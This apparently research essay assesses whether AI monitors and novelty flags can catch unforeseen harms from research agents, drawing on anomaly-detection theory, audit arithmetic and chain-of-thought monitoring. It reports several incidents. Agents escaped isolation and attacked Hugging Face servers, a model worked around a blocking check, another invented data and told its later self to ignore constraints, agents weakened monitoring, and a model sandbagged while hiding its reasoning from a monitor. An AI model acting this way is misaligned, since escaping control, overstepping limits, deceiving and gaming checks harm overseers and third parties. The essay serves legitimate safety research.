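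The monitor trained on the full set flags far fewer outputs, and its flags are much stronger evidence of harm. Its false alarm rate is uncertain because the gaming category has only 438 harmless responses in total, so a rate of 0.007 amounts to at most three false alarms. But even if the true rate were three times as high, auditors would still read more than eight times as many harmful outputs as with the untrained monitor. With a tight audit budget, the training probably helped, even on a kind of misbehaviour it did not include.

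The more serious problem for a control argument is that the same monitor's recall differed between kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would report a recall of 99.6%, but its recall on gaming was 22%. Hiring more auditors would not help with the other 78% of gaming, because the monitor never flagged it.

These results cover two small models and one training method, in which the researchers adjusted a limited number of added weights during a single pass through the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might carry over better. On the other hand, specification gaming is a fairly easy example of an unfamiliar harm, because any language model has presumably been trained on a good deal of text about people who cheat on tests. A harm that appears in no text at all would be harder to recognise.

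### Broad monitors without special training

Larger models with no special training missed much less of the gaming. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed 18% of it, Gemini-2.5-Flash 21% and DeepSeek-V3 10%. With the prompt that required evidence, all three missed 5% or less. This favours a broad monitor over one specialised in known misbehaviour, at least for a developer who is mainly worried about misses.

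The three models again raised many false alarms, flagging between 50% and 75% of the harmless responses in the gaming category, depending on the model and the prompt. GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt flagged 82% of the gaming responses and 50% of the harmless ones, so a flag from it multiplies the odds of gaming by only about 1.6. In the running example, that raises the odds that an output is harmful from 1 in 5,000 to roughly 1 in 3,000.

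The benchmark may exaggerate the problem. Its harmless responses in this category come from tasks that gave the model an incentive to cheat, and a monitor that can see this incentive may be more likely to flag any response. Ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and the others are also far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may be much better at distinguishing gaming from honest work.

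Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce far too many flags for auditors who can read 200 a day, so a broad monitor has to improve enormously before people can check its flags. Alternatively, a more expensive AI system can check them first, as at OpenAI.

### Failures that OpenAI's tests had not captured

OpenAI suspended its internal use of the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture after the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI described several of the failures in its July account of long-running models.

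In one incident, the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on OpenAI's Slack, but the contest rules ask entrants to post publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest rules and got past restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

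This leak did little damage, and the contest even gained from it. But catch-and-contain works only if the harm can still be contained once the misbehaviour is caught. By the time OpenAI could close the submission, other people already had the method. If a research system leaked the design of something dangerous, its operators would be in the same position.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. An automatic check blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around the check. It said openly that it was doing so, both to the user and in its written reasoning. According to OpenAI, each step could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Anyone who read the whole record would have recognised the misbehaviour, but the safeguard checked only one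 action at a time.

OpenAI says that limiting and monitoring use revealed the failures. It does not say whether a monitor or a member of staff noticed them first. If staff did, the episode is a good argument for having people watch a new system closely, but we learn little from it about what an automatic monitor can do.

During the pause, OpenAI wrote new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session and can pause it. The user then decides whether the model should continue. This makes the user the auditor, and they may be inclined to let the model carry on because they are waiting for the result.

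OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The account gives no figures, and the model may not have repeated its original behaviour. A low severity rating can also partly reflect luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and nothing happened because the command timed out. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

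In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for its candour but found none of the failures especially surprising. An AI system that gets around its restrictions to finish a task is one of the oldest worries in the field. thezvi accepts monitoring as one defence among several, but objects to relying on it in the longer term to catch a model that keeps trying to escape.

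The remark that the failures were expected seems right, and that makes the gap in the tests more worrying. People had written about this type of failure for years, yet OpenAI's tests did not detect the form it took. A developer can know about a type of harm and still have no test that would reveal the next instance.

### The Hugging Face incident and its replay

A much more serious incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on an internal-only research model. According to Diario TI, agents based on this model left the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and coordinated their work on an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's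 research clusters. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect customer data.

The monitors for this sort of misbehaviour were not running on those evaluations, so the incident is not evidence that the monitors would have failed to recognise the attack. It still counts against the control argument, because that argument depends on safeguards being in place wherever a capable system is used, and a cybersecurity test is an obvious place to need them.

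Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI control. OpenAI chose the range of dates for them to investigate (METR, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

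Their report came out in August, and OpenAI made its claim about its improved monitors two months later. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then. The company replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

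With a margin of 30 hours, the monitors could have been many times slower and still have given enough warning. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the alert had received top priority and staff had used the full half-hour OpenAI allows for checking such alerts, the job would have stopped about an hour after the escape. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they reached any outside service, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

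But the replay is weak evidence about unforeseen harms, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what had happened. Even if nobody tuned them to this record, everyone involved knew by then that agents might leave their environment, talk to each other and attack another company. Before July, the same staff had not thought these evaluations needed monitoring. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

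The replay also cannot show how agents would respond to the monitors. The agents in the recording faced no misalignment monitors, and agents that knew of the new ones might have written less about their plans or divided the work differently. The replay can show that the monitors recognise this attack when nobody hides it from them, which is useful, but a control argument needs considerably more evidence than that.

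### How OpenAI's layers deal with the unknown

The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that the company calls activation probes. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* lists what the reviewer looks for: deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The categories are broad enough to cover new methods of doing any of these things. An output that causes harm in another way, such as a research result with a hidden, unintended mistake, would fit none of them.

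If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code to check what happened. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. One looks for incidents that people need to stop, such as an agent gaining access to a system without permission. The other looks for behaviour worth studying, so researchers may see unexpected conduct even when it is not urgent. Diario TI reports that, for sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Network records can reveal an outside connection that the agent's own account leaves out.

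OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, in case they miss unknown forms of misbehaviour. Suppose the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, but the reviewer always recognises it. Each instance then has a 5% chance of being found. The chance of finding at least one passes 50% only at the 14th instance and reaches 95% at the 59th. Random sampling is therefore a sensible way to discover misbehaviour that a model repeats every day, but it offers little protection against misbehaviour that does serious harm the first time.

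The sampling matters less where OpenAI is most worried. It sends training runs of its most advanced models, and internal use of its coding agent Codex, to the reviewer without first using the probes. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. But even reviewing everything does not help if the reviewer does not recognise the harm.

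### A breach that monitors caught as it happened

In September, a model in training found a way to reach the live internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going. According to The Tribune, OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

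This is much better evidence than the replay, and probably the best single result supporting the view that monitors can handle unexpected misbehaviour. The monitors had no record of this breach to learn from, the model was free to choose its actions, and the alert reached a person who acted on it.

The model's behaviour was still a known harm, reached by a new route. After July, unauthorised internet access must have been one of the main things everyone was watching for. Such access also always requires data to cross the environment's boundary. The September catch therefore supports the claim that monitors can recognise a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, but it has little bearing on harms that a monitor lacks the knowledge or concepts to recognise.

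One catch is also very little evidence about a monitor's recall. If a monitor caught one breach in five, its developer could still report a success after five breaches, and the other four might never come to light. To calculate recall, the developer would need to know the total number of breaches, including the undetected ones. Moreover, 18 minutes is fast enough only if the harm takes longer than that. In July the agents took more than a day to get from their first escape to Hugging Face's systems, but publishing a dangerous design takes seconds.

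OpenAI did not treat the catch as proof that monitoring was enough. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI describes monitoring as one of several layers and considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI had meanwhile found agents weakening one of its internal monitoring systems during two coding tasks and did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

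### How new were the harms?

OpenAI published six further reports of misbehaviour on 16 September, along with a framework for disclosing more. It intends to publish such reports quickly, even before it has explained or fixed the behaviour. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the six. Some of the behaviours are so odd that a tester would be unlikely to think of them in advance.

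The table places them, roughly, under headings that OpenAI uses for tests of known failures in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

| What the model did | Closest known type of failure |
|---|---|
| Wrote summaries for its later self with instructions to ignore its constraints | Circumventing restrictions |
| Told its later self to make up missing historical information and to be open about it only if asked | Misleading users |
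| Tried to obtain income data without authorisation, failed, and invented plausible figures | Improper actions, misleading users |
| Tried to put data on the internet itself so that it would have a page to cite | Improper actions, misleading users |
| Used an internal software repository as a message board | Unauthorised coordination |
| Shared files with other copies of itself, against instructions | Unauthorised coordination |

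The attempt to create a page to cite is an example of a surprising action with a familiar fault. The model had found data about a lake but had no web address to cite for it, so it tried to create one. Probably nobody had a test for this, but a reviewer who read the transcript would see straight away that the model was publishing something without permission and presenting its own upload as a source.

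In 27 cases an unreleased model wrote summaries that resembled the messages people use to talk a chatbot out of its rules. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in one of them the model told itself to be "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots." OpenAI could see no obvious way this would have earned the model a higher reward. A monitor that looked only for behaviour with a plausible motive might therefore have ignored it, although the words are easy to recognise.

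The table doesn't show that OpenAI's list of known failures is nearly complete. When the company identifies a new failure, it often writes a fixed set of tests for it, so the list grows to include failures that have already happened. The list's headings are also so broad that almost any misbehaviour by an agent could go under "improper actions". OpenAI says that how well its measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question.

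The process behind these reports can also find only misbehaviour that somebody recognises in a transcript. NPR notes that all six cases came to light during training or evaluation, and quotes an analyst who welcomes the new framework but points out that it remains internal and voluntary. Even a compulsory process run by outsiders would miss misbehaviour that nobody recognised.

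## Can flagging whatever looks unusual fill the gap?

If a monitor may not recognise harm, a developer can try flagging unusual outputs instead. A novelty flag is an alert that fires when an output is unlike earlier ones, whether or not it looks harmful. If auditors read every flagged output, they should see the first example of an unforeseen kind of harmful output, even though nobody designed the monitor to find it.

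Computer security specialists have looked for intruders by flagging unusual activity since the 1980s, a method called anomaly detection. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called out-of-distribution detection, where the goal is to determine whether an input came from a different source than a model's training data.

Flagging unusual outputs works best when ordinary outputs are similar. If an agent files invoices all day and then deletes an inbox, a flag could catch the deletion without a rule against it. A research system is harder to monitor this way because its ordinary work includes unusual outputs.

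### Scoring how unusual an output is

The flag needs a score for how unusual an output is and a threshold above which it fires. The developer can set the threshold to fit the audit budget. In the running example, auditors can read 0.2% of outputs, so the developer could score a month of past outputs and choose the value that only 0.2% of them exceeded.

A density score uses a model of past outputs that gives each possible output x a probability p(x). The usual score is −log p(x), so improbable outputs score high. For text and code, length also raises the score, because every extra token lowers the probability. Using base-10 logarithms, a routine program of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, scores about 301. A strange program of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, scores only 100. Dividing by length gives about 0.3 for the routine program and 1 for the strange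 one, so the strange program correctly scores higher.

A distance score turns each output into a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far that list lies from the lists of earlier outputs. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much each feature normally varies. Let f(x) be the features of output x, μ_c the average features of a known type c, and Σ a matrix that records how the features vary together. The score is

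min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose programs of the only known type average 500 lines, with a standard deviation of 200, and open an average of two outside connections, with a standard deviation of one. If the two features vary independently, a program with 900 lines and two connections scores (400/200)² = 4. A program with 500 lines and eight connections scores (6/1)² = 36, so it stands out much more. But if the developer had left connections out of the features, this second program would score 0.

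A confidence score relies on a classifier that sorts outputs into known types. The monitor flags an output when the classifier gives no type a high probability. Developers can instead apply these scores to a model's internal activity.

### How the scores fail

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures what people want to know, which is whether the output came from a different distribution from the training data. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known type to choose, and a distance score measures whether the features are far from familiar ones. For example, a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may be quite confident that an aeroplane is one of them.

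In one test, researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. This score ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture of a familiar class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features barely separated them.

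Choosing better features helps, but it requires knowing what to look for. When Li and colleagues kept the features that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar collection, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten percentage points on average. For one of the models they tested, the best features for one unfamiliar collection made the score worse at detecting others.

A developer can also train the classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. A monitor faces a similar problem with unforeseen kinds of harmful output, because the examples of strange outputs a developer supplies help mainly with outputs that are strange in a similar way.

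A developer might instead train several models and flag any output on which their predictions differ. Li and colleagues find that such methods can get worse as familiar data accumulate, because the models become more confident on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. This would be a problem for a monitor that receives 100,000 new outputs a day.

Larger models trained on more varied data do better, though progress is slow. Even the features of the largest image model in the study, which was trained on data from across the internet, left an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection. The error remained when the researchers used those features to train a simple classifier on labelled examples of both kinds, so no score based on the features could remove it.

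Most of these results concern images. The main test on text used BART, a small language model by current standards, to classify pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pairs, the confidence scores missed more than 95% of pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would have missed 95%. The result is poor, but an advanced model that reads an agent's code may have much better features than a small classifier of sentence pairs.

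### Why an accurate density model may not help

Density scores directly measure how probable an output is, so they seem the most principled option, but they have failed in surprising ways. A model trained on pictures of clothing gives higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothes. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that this happens in one family of models because they learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows. A density model of computer programs could presumably make a similar mistake and rate a harmful program as ordinary because its formatting and variable names are conventional.

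Researchers disagree about why this kind of flagging fails. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, mainly blame inaccurate models. They reason that a collection of clothing pictures would never yield a handwritten digit, even after infinitely many draws, so a perfect model would give the digit a probability of zero and a monitor would always flag it. Li and colleagues think the failures would persist with better models, because p(x), the probability of an output under the familiar data, contains no information about where unfamiliar outputs come from.

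They illustrate this with single numbers. Familiar outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model of the familiar outputs treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although a new output is far more likely to be near +2. It ranks a random new output as more unusual than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, treats larger numbers as more unusual and ranks the pair correctly about 92% of the time.

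A control argument based on flagging unusual outputs depends on whether harmful outputs overlap with familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that if they do, no test of single outputs can be perfect, even with exact knowledge of the familiar ones. Their defence of density scores assumes no overlap, which is reasonable for images of clothes and digits. The assumption is much less reasonable for a research system, because the same system produces both the harmless and the harmful outputs, and it might produce a program with a hidden flaw during ordinary work.

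In the earlier example of an unfamiliar program, the monitor compared how often harmless and harmful work would produce it. A density score uses only the frequency for harmless work. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend using the ratio of two such frequencies as the principled approach. But the ratio requires some model of harmful work, and the developer doesn't have one for an unforeseen kind of harm.

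### What the impossibility results assume

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score can beat chance against every possible source of unfamiliar outputs. Suppose one system writes 1,000 different programs with equal probability, and one of them is harmful. A second system writes only the harmful one. All 1,000 programs have the same density score, so at any threshold the second system is flagged exactly as often as the first.

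The theorem assumes that the test sees one output at a time and that many different outputs can share a score. Anyone who saw two or three outputs of the second system would notice the repetition. The theorem also doesn't rule out a score that works well against the sources a developer cares about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the developer has to specify those sources. That is reasonable in most applications, but it is a problem here because the flag was meant to catch harms that nobody could specify.

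In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study whether a method that learns only from familiar examples can approach the best achievable performance as it sees more of them. They require a single guarantee to cover every source of data under consideration, including every unfamiliar one. They find a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy, then prove that learning is impossible in several settings that violate it. They note that the theorems' assumptions may not hold in some practical situations.

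*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a method can learn to detect unfamiliar outputs in one setting, where familiar and unfamiliar outputs never overlap. The method must be able to represent every possible division of outputs into familiar and unfamiliar, except the one that calls everything unfamiliar. If there are finitely many possible outputs, it is enough to memorise them and call an output familiar only if it has appeared before. This would suit a system that mostly repeats itself. But a research system rarely produces exactly the same design twice, so memorisation would flag nearly everything until the sample became impossibly large.

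*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the number of examples a method needs is allowed to depend on the source of the data. However, a developer making a safety case may still know only that enough examples would make the flag reliable, but not how many are enough for their particular system.

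These theorems show that a novelty flag can't be guaranteed to work without assumptions about what the unfamiliar outputs will be like, but they don't rule out a flag being useful.

### Axelsson's objection about base rates

Even a good score can produce an unusable flag if harmful outputs are very rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this argument about a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. This makes 100,000 events of ten records, two of them intrusions. Let I mean that an event is an intrusion and A that it sets off an alarm. By Bayes' theorem,

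P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)].

Here P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 66%.

If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that are real drops to about 58%. But if it catches every intrusion and the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, that share drops to about 2%. Whether the alarms are usable therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on recall.

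Axelsson thinks that even one false alarm for every real one may be too many. He had no experiments on network security staff to draw on, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators would stop trusting such an alarm. He repeats old advice about burglar alarms that an intruder does best while a building is in normal use, when the guards are used to false alarms. An AI system trying to cause harm could likewise benefit if its auditors were used to false alarms.

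Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, and often far more. Detectors that looked for known attacks came closer to meeting the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. He therefore left open whether anyone could detect new attacks without anomaly detection. His evidence on anomaly detectors came from very few tests, all more than 25 years old, so the particular rates are of little use today, but the arithmetic still applies.

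The research system in the running example also has 100,000 events a day, but 20 of them are harmful. That is ten times the rate in Axelsson's network, which makes flagging easier. For half of its alarms to be real, a flag that caught all 20 could fire on only 20 harmless events a day, or 1 in 5,000.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection about meaning

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators seldom used anomaly detectors that had done well in academic studies. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter has examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has examples only of ordinary traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect.

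They also describe a "semantic gap" between the detector's result and what an operator needs to know. An alarm shows that some traffic is unlike earlier traffic, but not whether it is an attack. The usual explanation is that somebody has started using a new program or moved a large file. Network traffic varies enormously even without an attacker, so something is always unusual. Whether an activity is acceptable also depends on the organisation, since a university may allow things that a company forbids.

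Reviewing a program flagged as unusual takes more work than reviewing one flagged as insecure, because the auditor has little idea what to look for and must consider everything that might be wrong. An auditor who lacks the relevant concept may also read the whole output and approve it. For example, chlorofluorocarbons would have set off a novelty flag in 1930, but an inspector would have found nothing wrong with them.

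Sommer and Paxson recommend using anomaly detection for a narrow purpose, with a clear idea of which attacks the detector should find and why they would look unusual. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants to detect, say, unexpected network connections, but it is hard to follow if the flag is meant to catch every harm that other checks miss.

### What 200 audits cover

If a novelty flag fires on 1% of an ordinary system's outputs, auditors can read one in five of the flagged outputs. If a system seeks novelty, the same flag might fire on half of its outputs. That would produce 50,000 flagged outputs a day, and the auditors could read only one in 250.

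The table assumes that the flag catches all 20 harmful outputs, which is generous, and that auditors choose at random among the flagged ones.

| | Ordinary system | Novelty-seeking system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged a day | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of flagged outputs that auditors read | 1 in 5 | 1 in 250 |
| Chance that a flagged output is harmful | 2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful outputs that auditors read a day | 4 | 0.08 |

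For the novelty-seeking system, auditors find a harmful output about once every 12 or 13 days, compared with every 25 days if they read at random. Although the flag catches every harmful output, it only doubles their chances, because it excludes just half of the outputs.

The figure of 200 is also too optimistic if unfamiliar outputs take longer to read. The 25 people who can read 200 designs a day at an hour each would finish only five a day if each took 40 hours. They would read one flagged output in 10,000 and find a harmful one every 500 days on average.

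### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until only 200 outputs a day exceed it. This catches harmful outputs only if they are among the most unusual. Suppose that the novelty scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that those of harmful outputs centre on 3 with the same spread. With the threshold at about 2.9, the auditors read every flagged output, including about 11 of the 20 harmful ones.

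Now suppose half of the harmless outputs also centre on 3, because the system is producing new designs. To keep flags at 200, the developer has to raise the threshold to about 5.65. This removes the backlog, but each harmful output then has a 0.4% chance of exceeding the threshold, so auditors still read 0.08 harmful outputs a day. It would help if harmful outputs were usually stranger than valuable ones, but there is no general reason to expect that.

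A developer could instead compare each output with the system's recent work. Designs that looked strange at first would no longer set off the flag once the system had produced thousands like them. Sheth and colleagues similarly recommend that overseers update their thresholds as exploration proceeds.

A moving comparison can miss a gradual change. Suppose the flag fires when an output is more than 3 units from the average of the previous seven days, and the system's outputs move by half a unit a day. Each day's outputs are 2 units from that average, so the flag never fires. After 30 days the outputs are 15 units from where they began. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity in this way. The developer can also keep comparing new outputs with the original ones, but this brings back the flags that the moving comparison removed.

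Grouping similar outputs can save auditors a lot of reading. If software sorts the 50,000 flagged outputs into 200 groups, auditors can read one from each. If all 20 harmful outputs form their own group, reading one would reveal them. But if they are scattered among 200 groups of 250, the auditors have only a 1 in 250 chance of reading each one, and the expected number of harmful outputs they read is again 0.08.

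Grouping therefore works if the features that define the groups are related to the harm. Software that groups programs by purpose might put an insecure payment program with 249 secure ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the right features will be difficult to find before anyone has seen the harm. Outputs that are each new in a different way may each need their own group, in which case there would be far more than 200 groups to read.

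Auditors could also wait for repeated alarms before investigating. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer networks, where a single alarm may not make it likely that a user is a hacker. Suppose auditors investigate agents that each produce many outputs, one agent in 5,000 is harmful, and a harmful agent's outputs always set off the flag. If the flag also fires on 1% of harmless outputs, each alarm multiplies the odds that the agent is harmful by 100, so two alarms bring them to about 2 to 1. If it fires on half of harmless outputs, each alarm only doubles the odds, and it takes 13 alarms before the agent is more likely harmful than not.

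This calculation treats alarms as independent, but an honest agent working on an original idea would set off the flag every time. Waiting also gives up the chance to stop the first harmful output, so it works better against a network intruder who needs several attempts than against a system that could publish one dangerous design.

The last remedy, proposed by Sheth and colleagues, is a novelty or complexity budget, which restricts how fast or how far successive outputs can change. In the running example, the developer could match the budget to the number of outputs auditors can read by letting only 200 flagged outputs a day leave the system. Auditors would then read all of them instead of one in 250.

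Auditing 200 outputs a day leaves the other 49,800 unaudited. If the developer stores them for later, the backlog reaches about 1.5 million in 30 days, so in practice the system has to discard them or produce far fewer. Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their argument is informal, but the audit limit gives a concrete example. With 200 audits a day, the developer can check everything unusual only if the system produces either many ordinary outputs or a few original ones.

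These numbers may overstate the loss from a cap, because most of what a novelty-seeking system produces is useless. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for programs and needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. If a developer can test designs for usefulness inside a closed environment and audit only the best, discarding the rest loses little of value. But the test must not let anything dangerous happen before the audit, and some useful outputs will also be harmful.

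Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This is stricter than a daily cap because small steps cannot add up to a large departure. It also excludes any valuable result far from earlier work. They accept that the right balance depends on the use, and would allow more novelty in art and games than in drug discovery.

### Two opposite errors

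A novelty flag fires on many of the outputs people most want from a research system. A flag based on earlier work on Erdős's unit distance conjecture would probably have given the disproof a very high score, and the disproof was worth the effort of reading. But if a system produced thousands of equally surprising results, its successes would use up the audit budget.

The flag also misses harm that resembles ordinary work. The ten safety papers that all rest on one unproven theory could look like any other ten papers. Insecure code is often ordinary code with one check left out. A system that was trying to cause harm and knew about the flag would have reason to make its harmful outputs as conventional as possible.

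Suppose the system makes its harmful outputs look ordinary enough that the flag fires on only two of the 20, while still firing on half of the harmless ones. Auditors who rely on the flag then read 2 × 1/250 = 0.008 harmful outputs a day, or one every 125 days. Random reading would find them five times as often, one every 25 days. The developer can limit this damage by splitting the budget equally, with 100 readings a day for flagged outputs and 100 for outputs chosen at random. The random readings would find a harmful output about every 50 days, whatever the system does to look ordinary.

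## Can watching the model's reasoning or internal activity help?

Monitors and auditors who can't tell whether an output is harmful may still be able to judge how the system produced it. Suppose a research system proposes an enzyme that no reader can assess from its sequence. If the system wrote in its working notes that it chose this enzyme for giving off a poison that reviewers won't test for, anyone who reads the notes will want to stop it, even if they know no biology.

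Developers can look for evidence about whether an output is harmful in the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. To use internal activity, they can train a detector on known examples of deception, or check whether a good result had the same internal causes as results they already trust. These methods work best when the model knows it is doing something wrong, and are much weaker when it comes across something dangerous that neither it nor the monitor understands.

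### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its flagship model, highly destructive actions are usually incriminating even without the reasoning. But a model that does badly in a safety experiment may have made an honest mistake or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its actions can look the same in both cases, while its reasoning may show whether it was sandbagging.

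A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has to recognise a plan to do damage or to hide something, but it doesn't have to understand the particular harm. Such plans presumably read much the same in chemistry as in accounting.

OpenAI tested this by having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Some monitors were given only the reasoning, some only the actions, and some both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions, and they generally improved as the first model wrote more.

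Training can make a model's reasoning less useful as evidence. If developers lower a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may continue the misconduct but stop mentioning it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this, and so leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example when a monitor raises an alert during training. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, but it expects one if training puts enough pressure on the reasoning.

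### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra in September, monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mainly because Astra writes less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length from the two models, most of the gap disappeared, though not on every test.

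Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. Researchers measure this by giving a model a problem and an arbitrary rule about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an earlier study of 13 models, which followed the rule in 0.1% to 15.4% of attempts, depending on the model. These low rates were reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

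OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is quite confident that the change did not come from the model's architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Some outside experts had worried that such designs would eventually leave people unable to read any of a model's reasoning steps. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who feared that other companies would take these designs further even if OpenAI did not.

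In another test, OpenAI instructed the models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that looked specifically for sandbagging in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's but less than 11% of Astra's. If Astra sandbagged covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. In a partial exception, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and only mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. The model then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw the actions caught all of these attacks. In the sandbagging test, by contrast, merely mentioning the monitor made little difference.

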